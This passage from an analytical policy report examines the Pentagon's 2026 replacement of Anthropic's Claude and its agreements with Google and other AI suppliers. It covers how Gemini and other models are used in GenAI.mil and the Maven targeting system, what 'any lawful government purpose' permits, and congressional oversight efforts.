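Neither case is necessarily over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the matter, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings for the executive, which is a fairly small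 sample.

In early September, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic was back in Trump's favour, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026). No settlement appears to have followed by early December.

The Pentagon meanwhile continued removing Claude, a job originally due to be finished by the end of August. In September Michael said it was about 90% complete and that all the Palantir work had been transferred months earlier. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had confirmed it no longer used Anthropic's products. Several sources told the BBC that staff had kept using Claude until the start of October, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳.

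### The agreements of 1 May

In its press release on its deals with Google and seven other companies, the Pentagon said one purpose was to prevent "vendor lock". It also said the models would help "streamline data synthesis" and support troops' decisions in complex operations, according to passages of the release that Warren (2026) quoted in her July letter to Hegseth. Michael described the goal more bluntly as "an unfair advantage" and "absolute decision superiority".

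Only some of the eight companies offer a replacement for Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) offer leading general-purpose models. NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are large cloud providers, and many customers use other companies' models through cloud services. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told a reporter that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers", which is probably closer to the number of substitutes.

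### Whether more suppliers reduce the risk

The Pentagon argues that it relied on one model for classified work, that this was dangerous, and that having more suppliers reduces the danger, provided they all allow any lawful use. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others, so each needs to be checked separately.

The Pentagon did rely on Claude. Removing it took about seven months from Hegseth's announcement and ran past the deadline, even with the president demanding it. A former defence official told the BBC that tools like these are painful to take out once they are part of a larger system. Still, the Pentagon moved about nine-tenths of the work in a little over six months, so switching was difficult but possible. Michael said the transition had "been great", that users of the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and that they found Grok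 much faster. But he gave no measurements, and because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, he had strong reason to present the switch as a success.

It is less clear that this reliance exposed the Pentagon to a sudden loss of service. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, but the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted this. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The installed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

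A supplier cannot switch off a model already installed, but it can do slower harm by withholding the next one or training it differently, and an old model soon loses much of its value. The D.C. Circuit majority rightly noted that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. The same danger comes with Gemini or any other model whose maker controls the training.

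The Pentagon ended the service; Anthropic did not withdraw anything. By the Pentagon's account, Anthropic came closest to doing so when one of its executives questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

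Having more suppliers can reduce lock-in, but only if the Pentagon also builds its software so that one model can replace another. Otherwise it could end up locked in to several suppliers at once, with Gemini embedded in one system and Grok in another, and neither able to do the other's job. Waldron said officials were asking cloud companies to make their services work together for this reason, though he is not a neutral source, since Oracle stands to gain from that work. He expected different models to suit different tasks, such as writing code or targeting. Specialisation would improve performance, but it would also make the models harder to substitute for one another.

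Adding suppliers does little about hidden flaws in the models. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. A second model gives the Pentagon a useful comparison, but it is also a black box and needs testing too.

The requirement that all suppliers accept the same terms affects technical risk and bargaining risk differently. Suppose the Pentagon had four working models, three available for any lawful use and the fourth, Claude, subject to Anthropic's two restrictions. Claude would be as good a backup as the others for translation, logistics, coding and most intelligence work, and the Pentagon would still have three models for the restricted uses. Removing Claude would leave it with one fewer backup for ordinary tasks and no more for the restricted ones. On technical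 grounds alone, the Pentagon should have kept Claude as one of several suppliers.

The best technical reply is that a contractor building Claude into a larger product, and the officer using that product, would have to keep track of which functions Anthropic prohibited. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use. The burden is real, though the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions while vetting Anthropic for its top secret clearance and buying its products.

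Identical terms strengthen the Pentagon's bargaining position much more. Once several suppliers have agreed to allow any lawful use, the Pentagon can replace the next one that asks for a binding limit. Michael's strongest evidence for wanting this is his account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No military would want to depend on such a call during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, but a company that grants exceptions one at a time has some say in those decisions.

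Having several suppliers under the same terms reduces both kinds of risk. Technical risk falls because there are more working models, whatever the contracts allow. Bargaining risk falls because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier if one insists on conditions, reasonable or not. Switching suppliers works only while they do not share an objection. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities, according to the docket that Clearinghouse reproduces. Staff objections had already led Google to give up one Pentagon contract.

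The designation adds a threat to this ordinary competition. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, similarly argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign sabotage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. Nobody has published evidence that fear of a designation influenced Google, which had been moving towards military work for more than a year. But Google negotiated knowing what had happened to Anthropic when it refused, so its signature is weak evidence that it thought the terms were good.

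### Whether the deals were meant to press Anthropic

Warren argues that the Pentagon's talk of vendor lock hid another purpose. She wrote that "it would appear" the Pentagon was using its negotiations with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic into giving up its limits. She cited a New York Times report from 1 May that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use". She also asked Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies terms, or narrower language, that he had not offered Anthropic in February.

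The timing gives her some support. News of xAI's classified deal came the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, and OpenAI's amendment is dated 27 February, the day the ultimatum expired. In the meeting, Hegseth cited other vendors as a reason to accept his terms. Michael's word "counterstatement" also suggests he wanted Anthropic, or at least its supporters, to take notice.

The Pentagon can argue that it was already pursuing several suppliers, including Anthropic, when it signed the prototype agreements in July 2025, long before the dispute. Michael's worry about a model falling behind would apply even if Anthropic had agreed to everything. Showing one supplier that its rivals will accept better terms is also a normal part of competitive buying, and not improper. Lin ruled against the Pentagon on almost everything else but did not question its right to switch suppliers.

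These replies count against the claim that diversification was only a pretext. They don't refute Warren's narrower claim that the Pentagon also used the deals as leverage, since the same contracts could serve both purposes. But the direct evidence that the Pentagon intended to pressure Anthropic is thin, consisting of one newspaper's account of what unnamed officials hoped. The answer to Warren's question about the terms would be better evidence. If the Pentagon gave Google or OpenAI a concession that it had refused Anthropic, the need for backup models alone would not explain the difference.

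## What the US military uses Gemini for

The documented uses of Gemini at the Pentagon are office tasks on unclassified networks. No one appears to have publicly confirmed any specific classified task that Gemini performs. Officials have said what commercial AI models in general should do on classified networks, and other descriptions are guesses based on what those networks normally carry.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

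GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. Hegseth said in a launch video that the software would help the military quickly analyse video and imagery, Bloomberg reported. The official announcement, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), gave the broader aim of an "AI-first" workforce. Since then, officials have mostly described using it for paperwork. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) mentions job descriptions and reports to Congress.

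The agents that Google introduced in March 2026 do similar work. Staff describe a routine job in ordinary English, and a tool called Agent Designer builds an agent for it. Examples include summarising action items and drafting award submissions (Executive Gov, 2026). Users had built more than 100,000 agents by late April, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

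Gemini was the only model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal for almost nine months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the other two models became available there on 31 August. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, so staff use of the portal is not evidence of classified use. The Pentagon expects ChatGPT to help with planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned travel forms.

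### What the usage figures measure

When the portal opened, 80,000 people were using it. According to Constantin, Michael said in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using it each day. Gemini was on the portal from the first day, so Constantin can't be right to attribute the growth partly to its addition. Michael blamed the slow start on confusion among staff, and the Pentagon has since clarified its rules on using AI.

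The daily figure would be about 43% of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people, a surprisingly high share for a single day given that many of them are troops without a desk job. Michael may have been counting everyone who had ever used the portal.

Even an accurate count would show only that people opened the program, and some of them are required to. One official told Vincent in September that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The official wanted to force them to learn, but usage that results from such a rule is little evidence that the tool helped. Formal training lagged well behind use. Only 26,000 people had completed it by March, according to Parameter.

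A second official was much more critical, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil offered no API access and did not work inside an email inbox. "I can't build agents," the official added, although colleagues had already built 100,000 of them. Perhaps the official meant agents that can act inside other programs, which are far more useful than an assistant that drafts text in a chat window. The 100,000 also includes any agents that people built once to try the tool and never opened again. This is one person's experience, and the four-hour comparison is a rough estimate, but unlike the usage figures, it compares how long a job takes with and without good tools.

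Stanley said in April that Gemini saved thousands of staff hours a week. That is a measure of value, but he gave no method for it in his published remarks, and it is small for an organisation of this size. If the true figure was 9,000 hours, the saving would be about 22 seconds a week for each of 1.5 million users, or about a minute if only a third as many people were using Gemini in April. Either Stanley was being very cautious, or he had in mind a few offices where the savings were large.

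### Plans for classified networks

In March 2026, Michael gave one of the few official hints about what the Pentagon wants from Gemini in particular when he compared the strengths of the main models. He said Gemini had "some advantages because of their assets with YouTube, Nest Cams" (Nest Cams are Google's home security cameras), and he thought this made it suitable for robotics. The remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Michael was speaking generally and did not mention a classified project. The purposes in the Pentagon's 1 May announcement, such as combining data and supporting troops' decisions, applied to all eight companies.

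Google had permission to handle secret data well before it signed the April agreement. Its Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's software on machines at the customer's own site, received Impact Level 6 authorisation in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026). Google Cloud advertised this as a way for the Pentagon to use Gemini with secret data. The Pentagon could therefore have used Gemini on a secret network, but the authorisation isn't evidence that anyone did, and Michael's complaint about depending on a single vendor suggests that hardly anyone had.

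A shortage of hardware may have delayed or limited Gemini's use on classified networks. The talks in April 2026 covered extra racks of graphics processors for Google's classified cloud and the first installation of Google's own AI chips inside classified facilities. Five months later, the Pentagon was still short of computing power secure enough for classified work. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, calling this "one of our biggest challenges". We therefore can't tell from the signed contract when Gemini started running on classified networks, or on what scale.

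The military uses classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, as many articles on the April agreement note, but this is weak evidence about Gemini because much classified work is office work. For example, staff have to decide which intelligence they may share with an ally. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for targeting and battlefield data, has a feature for this that connects a language model to a library of disclosure policies. If Gemini did that job, it would handle classified material but play no part in weapons targeting.

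### The Maven Smart System in 2026

Critics worry most about targeting, and a language model would most likely be used for it in Maven, a Palantir system that grew out of the project Google left in 2018. Maven gathers intelligence from many sources onto one map, where users can pick a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons, and order a strike. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version by 2024, according to CSIS.

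The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the rise to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

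Stanley credits Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Epic Fury, or about 340 a day. Like the figures for GenAI.mil, this number measures volume and doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

It is also hard to tell how much of the speed comes from language models. Maven's basic detection work is done by computer vision models, which are trained to find objects in images. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it a further five times faster. But Maven was already much faster than older methods before it had Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.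 Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024, so most of that gain probably came from better detection and from having everything on one screen.

### From raw intelligence to a list of targets

Suppose intelligence staff are looking for mobile missile launchers hidden in a valley. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow CSIS's description of Maven.

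1. Drones film the valley and satellites take radar images of it. Intercepted messages and older written reports about the area sit in other databases.
2. Computer vision models scan the footage and draw a yellow box around every vehicle that resembles a launcher. They find 300.
3. Analysts check the boxes and throw out the fuel trucks and farm machinery, which leaves 60.
4. Maven shows the 60 vehicles on a map, along with friendly forces, nearby civilians and whatever else the military knows about the valley.
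5. An analyst asks an AI assistant which of the vehicles belong to a missile unit. The assistant answers that 12 probably do, and gives its reasons.
6. Staff put the 12 on a list of possible targets. A recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft for each one by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer decides whether to attack, and afterwards the staff use new footage to check the result.

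A language model is well suited to answering an analyst's questions. Fortune (2026) describes how an assistant that does this works, using Gemini as its example. The assistant first searches a secure library of classified reports that is indexed by meaning, so a search for "launcher" can also find a report about "missile vehicles". It then passes the question and the relevant reports to the language model, which writes an answer based on those reports. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets an ordinary commercial model answer questions about classified information that was not in its training data, so Google could supply Gemini for this work without building a special version.

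Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. In the example, a model might pick out vehicles that leave the same shed every third night. Batir said the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible courses of action.

The model does not order a strike in any of these roles. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). But in the example, the assistant narrowed 60 vehicles to 12. If it misread a report and confused two units, the officer would receive a short, well-explained list of the wrong vehicles. The officer could find the mistake by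 rereading the reports, but that would take some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Whether Gemini replaced Claude in Maven

Maven could probably run on Gemini. Maven uses language models through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which Palantir says can work with models from many companies. Google's April agreement includes the API access that such a product needs.

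The evidence that Maven runs on Gemini is weak. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, but testing doesn't show that Gemini was adopted. When Michael praised Claude's replacements in Maven in September, he named ChatGPT and Grok, and mentioned Gemini only as a hypothetical example of a model that lags behind. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that dropping Anthropic's models had not disrupted operations. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report that month, names OpenAI and Google as Claude's replacements in a subheading, but its text reports only that the Pentagon had expanded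 its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI and that the use of OpenAI's tools had grown.

A June court filing comes closest to an official statement about Gemini, though it doesn't name the model. The NAACP, a civil rights group, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres, and the Justice Department wanted the case dismissed. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by Stanley. He called xAI's Grok one of four leading proprietary models that could support national security work, and "one of just three" suitable for critical operations on secret and top secret networks.

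The four are presumably Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If Stanley left Claude out of the three because it had been designated a supply chain risk, Gemini was among them. But Claude was still running on classified networks in June, so he may have counted it and left out Gemini or ChatGPT. Either way, he was describing which models were suitable, and some of those may not be in use.

The lawyers also disclosed that Grok had worked through Maven during Epic Fury, when American forces struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours. They said Grok "enabled" these strikes. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), an AFP report published by Arab News, applies the same quotation to Maven, which gives Grok less credit. The government had acknowledged in March that it was using Claude in the same war, and its lawyers had an interest in making xAI's data centres sound indispensable.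 The filing is good evidence that Grok was used in Maven, but it doesn't reliably show how much Grok contributed.

Gemini could be in use in Maven without the public knowing, as Grok was during the war. Grok's use there became public only because of a dispute over air pollution, and in May CSIS still described Anthropic as the company behind Maven's language models and considered it unclear which competitors, if any, would join it. Michael's silence about Gemini in September is better evidence than the lack of public reports, since he was listing the models that Maven's users liked and had every reason to mention another success. It suggests that Gemini was not yet important in Maven, but his remarks don't show what Gemini does on the rest of the Pentagon's classified networks.

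## What "any lawful government purpose" permits

Commercial software usually comes with terms of use that forbid some things the law allows. The phrase "any lawful government purpose" sets most of those extra prohibitions aside, so the Pentagon may use Gemini in lawful ways that Google would rather not support. The reported exceptions are the named limits on surveillance and weapons, which lawyers doubt are binding. The phrase gives the Pentagon no new legal powers, because the law applies whatever a supplier's contract says. The range of permitted uses therefore depends on what the law forbids and who decides what the law means.

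### Four versions of the phrase

| Wording | Where it appears | How it might differ |
|---|---|---|
| "any lawful use" | The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy | Looks at each use |
| "any lawful government purpose" | The April agreement, as reported | Looks at the purpose, and refers to the government as a whole |
| "all lawful purposes" | Rival suppliers' terms | Looks at the purpose, without mentioning the government |
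| "lawful operational use" | The Pentagon's announcement of 1 May | Could leave out research and testing, if anyone read it strictly |

Officials and reporters treat "lawful purpose" and "lawful use" as interchangeable, and the people who wrote the terms probably meant the same thing by both. But an unlawful use can serve a lawful purpose. Suppose an officer trying to find a foreign spy searches an American's email without the warrant that the law requires. Finding the spy is a lawful purpose, so Google's wording, read literally, would allow the search. The officer would still be breaking the law. The wording would affect only whether the Pentagon had also broken its contract with Google, and not even that if the contract contains a separate promise to obey the law, as it may well do.

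The word "government" could matter more. Defence procurement rules have long used "government purpose" as a technical term in setting out what the Pentagon may do with a contractor's technical data. They define it as any activity in which the US government is a party, including sales to foreign governments. The Pentagon's prototype agreements are exempt from most procurement rules, so the April agreement did not have to use this definition. Still, a procurement lawyer would recognise the phrase and would not assume that it covered only the department that signed.

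Even a broad reading does not settle who may use the model. A Pentagon analyst who asks Gemini to prepare a report for immigration officers is serving a government purpose, though not a military one. Whether the immigration officers could log in themselves depends on the contract's access terms. Warren (2026) wrote to Google and six other suppliers on 6 July 2026 to ask whether their agreements prohibited support for immigration enforcement, including sharing intelligence with the Department of Homeland Security. She also asked whether the agreements covered the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both agencies are part of the Pentagon, so an agreement with the Pentagon would presumably cover them unless it excluded them.

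The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to set up joint exchanges of AI data and models. The memorandum cannot by itself expand Google's licence, but "any lawful government purpose" fits such exchanges better than wording limited to the Pentagon's own missions would.

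### Where the standard came from

Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) on 9 January. The memorandum gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. It names that office, although Defense One (2026) attributed the task to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

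Hegseth's order specified the result but not the contract language. LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had not yet released any such language, and no standard clause appears to have become public since. When officials negotiated with Google in April, they had more than two months left to carry out the order and may have had an unpublished template. That may be why the wording varies from one account to another.

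Besides setting a rule about contract wording, the same paragraph of the memorandum requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An official who took that literally could not have accepted any binding limit on a lawful use, which is a reason to doubt that Google's named limits bind the Pentagon.

Three days later Hegseth said in a speech that responsible AI meant truthful AI "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". Defense One concluded that a use of AI therefore has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

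Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that under the standard, "oversight becomes something the government must justify adding." Previously, the Pentagon started from a supplier's terms of use and had to ask for exceptions. Now it starts with broad permission, and an official who wants audit rights or extra testing has to argue for them. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, also finds that "any lawful use" shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. That is fair if the government manages the risk, but the memorandum also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

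The exact phrase in Google's agreement also appeared outside the Pentagon. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts that many federal agencies buy through, circulated a draft clause for AI purchases. The clause would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", whatever the supplier's commercial licence said, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). It would also have stopped suppliers from refusing to produce outputs because of their own discretionary policies, though they would not have had to retrain their models, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

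By mid-June the GSA had pulled back from that broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). So not every federal buyer insists on the phrase, and the Pentagon has held to it more firmly than the GSA has.

### Who decides that a use is lawful

"Lawful" can refer to rules of very different strength. The Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress bind the whole executive branch. A president can replace an executive order at any time, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, which calls for human judgment over the use of force. An officer who ignored that directive would be disobeying orders, but a court might not find the conduct unlawful.

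The Pentagon's lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful. A commander who is unsure about a strike asks a military lawyer, and a disputed question can go up to the Pentagon's general counsel. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel is above the general counsel, and the executive branch treats its opinions as binding. An executive order of February 2025 made the legal views of the president and the attorney general controlling for all executive branch employees, so a Pentagon lawyer who disagrees can object but cannot overrule them.

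In September 2025, for example, the US military began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, killing people on board. The administration argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and the Office of Legal Counsel reportedly supported the attacks in a classified opinion. Many outside experts said drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, which would make the killings unlawful.

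There is no evidence that the military used Gemini in these attacks. Suppose, though, that an officer wanted Gemini to pick out suspicious boats in surveillance video. The officer's superiors would say that the purpose was lawful. Google's lawyers might disagree, but under the reported terms Google cannot veto "lawful Government operational decision-making", and no reported clause names anyone outside the government to settle whether a decision is lawful. In practice, the executive branch would decide what the agreement permits. Warren told the companies that the Pentagon seemed free to use their technology as long as it could make a "plausible case" that its conduct was not unlawful. That is a low bar, especially since the government does not have to persuade the public if its legal opinion is classified.

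Courts can overrule the executive only if someone sues and shows a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them or was about to. Classified uses of AI create the same obstacle, because a person whose name Gemini put on a list would probably never learn of the list or Gemini's part in it. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

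Anthropic got two courts to hear its claims against the Pentagon because it knew exactly what the Pentagon had done to it. But those cases were about how the government had treated a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether any particular use of Claude was lawful.

That leaves people with security clearances, such as officials, inspectors general and members of Congress. Congress can change the law or refuse money, but its members need to know what is going on. Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, still had not seen the contracts in July. Some of the rules are secret too, since Trump's June memorandum provides for a classified annex. As is standard for presidential memoranda, it creates no rights enforceable in court. People can still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but not over the memorandum's own promises on civil liberties.

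### What happens when the law changes

The reported wording includes no date, so "lawful" most naturally means lawful at the time of the use. If so, changes in the law can expand or narrow the permitted uses without either party signing anything.

Less than six weeks after Google signed, the June memorandum cancelled National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security. It also cancelled the accompanying guidance, which listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised rights like free speech. Much of what the guidance listed is still illegal for other reasons, but an official can no longer refuse a request by citing the list. Under the memorandum, Hegseth also had to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

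A change in how the executive branch interprets an existing law is harder to notice. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel defined torture so narrowly that it allowed interrogation methods most lawyers considered illegal. The opinion stayed secret until someone leaked it in 2004, and the office then withdrew it. The torture statute did not change in those two years. If the government secretly reinterpreted a law that limits how it can use Gemini, Google could be supplying the service for purposes it believed were illegal without knowing that the interpretation had changed.

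New laws can also narrow the permission. If Congress banned a use of AI, the ban would apply to Gemini immediately, without Google having to request it.

### The argument from democratic authority

Hegseth and the White House defend the standard on democratic grounds. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Elected leaders, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how the country uses lawful force.
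2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Nobody elected the supplier, and it cannot see the circumstances in which troops are acting.
4. So a contract should permit whatever the law permits.

The June memorandum gives the fullest official version. It says public trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. It also says no company may have the ability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Hegseth made the same point in his February remark to Dario Amodei about vetoes.

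Anthropic largely accepts the first step. Amodei has said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The dispute is over the second. A company that announces in advance which uses it won't sell its product for doesn't prevent the government from using another product for them. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a version of this reply in her March letter to Hegseth, writing that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract or kept using Claude on unclassified systems (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk*, 2026).

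One answer is Michael's account that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for exceptions. A broader answer is that only a few companies make leading models, and Axios reported that Google and OpenAI both professed the same two red lines that had got Anthropic into trouble. If every supplier wrote the same limit into its contract and meant it, the Pentagon would have no alternative product, and the limit would work like a law even though nobody had voted for it.

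This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve or block particular operations, but a much weaker one against a fixed limit that both sides accept when they sign. An elected government that agrees not to use Gemini for some purpose has made that decision itself, and it can decline to renew the contract if it changes its mind. The Pentagon accepted two such limits from Anthropic before later asking for their removal.

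The government has since made such agreements harder to reach. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) takes this to mean companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". That reading is slightly broader than the text, which requires repeated conduct, but a supplier deciding whether to ask for a limit would be wise to assume it is correct.

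Warren's complaint about secrecy weakens the argument for trusting the government more than her point about other suppliers does. If that trust rests on accountability to voters, their representatives have to be able to find out what the government agreed to. The White House can reply that some of this work has to be secret and that commanders and agency heads remain accountable under the memorandum for staying within the law, but those officials answer to the president. Defenders of the standard could support giving Congress the contracts without giving Google a veto, which would strengthen their democratic argument.

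### The argument from gaps in the law

The opposing argument is that legislators can forbid only what they think of, and many activities never needed a law against them because they took too much labour. For instance, no agency could employ enough analysts to read everything it was legally allowed to collect. AI removes that practical limit without changing the law. Congress takes years to catch up, and until it does, "lawful" covers activities that no legislature ever considered allowing, and the only limit on them may be in a contract.

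Amodei made a similar argument about surveillance during the talks with the Pentagon. In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare, and that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. She concluded that a standard of all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians.

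She is right that the gaps exist, although their size differs between surveillance and weapons. Axios reported the week Google signed that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Axios that congressional attention had not kept up with the growing ties between AI companies and the military. But he said congressional offices had been getting in touch more often in the previous few weeks.

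The White House replies that existing protections apply to AI as they do to anything else. The June memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires them to respect the Constitution and privacy law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The assurances do not address the objection, which is about surveillance that is authorised and lawful only because nobody foresaw it.

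A better reply for supporters of the standard is that a company can drop its limits as easily as it adopts them, as Google did with its bans on weapons and surveillance. Its limits might also be badly drawn, since it doesn't know what the military needs. These points show that company policy is a poor substitute for legislation, but not that having neither is better. A limit in a signed contract is also harder to drop than a published principle, because changing it requires the other party's consent.

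The gaps are therefore a strong reason to pass new laws and a weaker reason to let suppliers set the rules. Contract limits make sense as a temporary measure only if Congress is likely to act.

### What Congress has tried

Warren first wrote to Hegseth and to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 March 2026, about a month before Google signed. She asked Hegseth about the designation of Anthropic and how far the military used AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. She asked Altman about OpenAI's new contract. She gave both until 6 April to reply. By July she was complaining to Hegseth about his "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers".

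Senator Elizabeth Warren's July letters went to Hegseth and to the seven companies in the 1 May announcement other than OpenAI. She asked Hegseth for the contract texts, and also whether talks with any other AI company had failed, whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of selecting targets, and how it checked the results. She asked Google and the others for a copy of the signed agreement and which "lawful operational use[s]" they understood it to allow. That last question is a good test of the standard, because a supplier that can't answer it has agreed to something it doesn't understand. She also urged the companies to publish the contracts in full (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone answered by the 20 July deadline or later.

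Legislation could force a reply, which a senator's letter cannot. The main bill that might have done so in 2026 was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy each year. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft with a new framework for military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the framework's language came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

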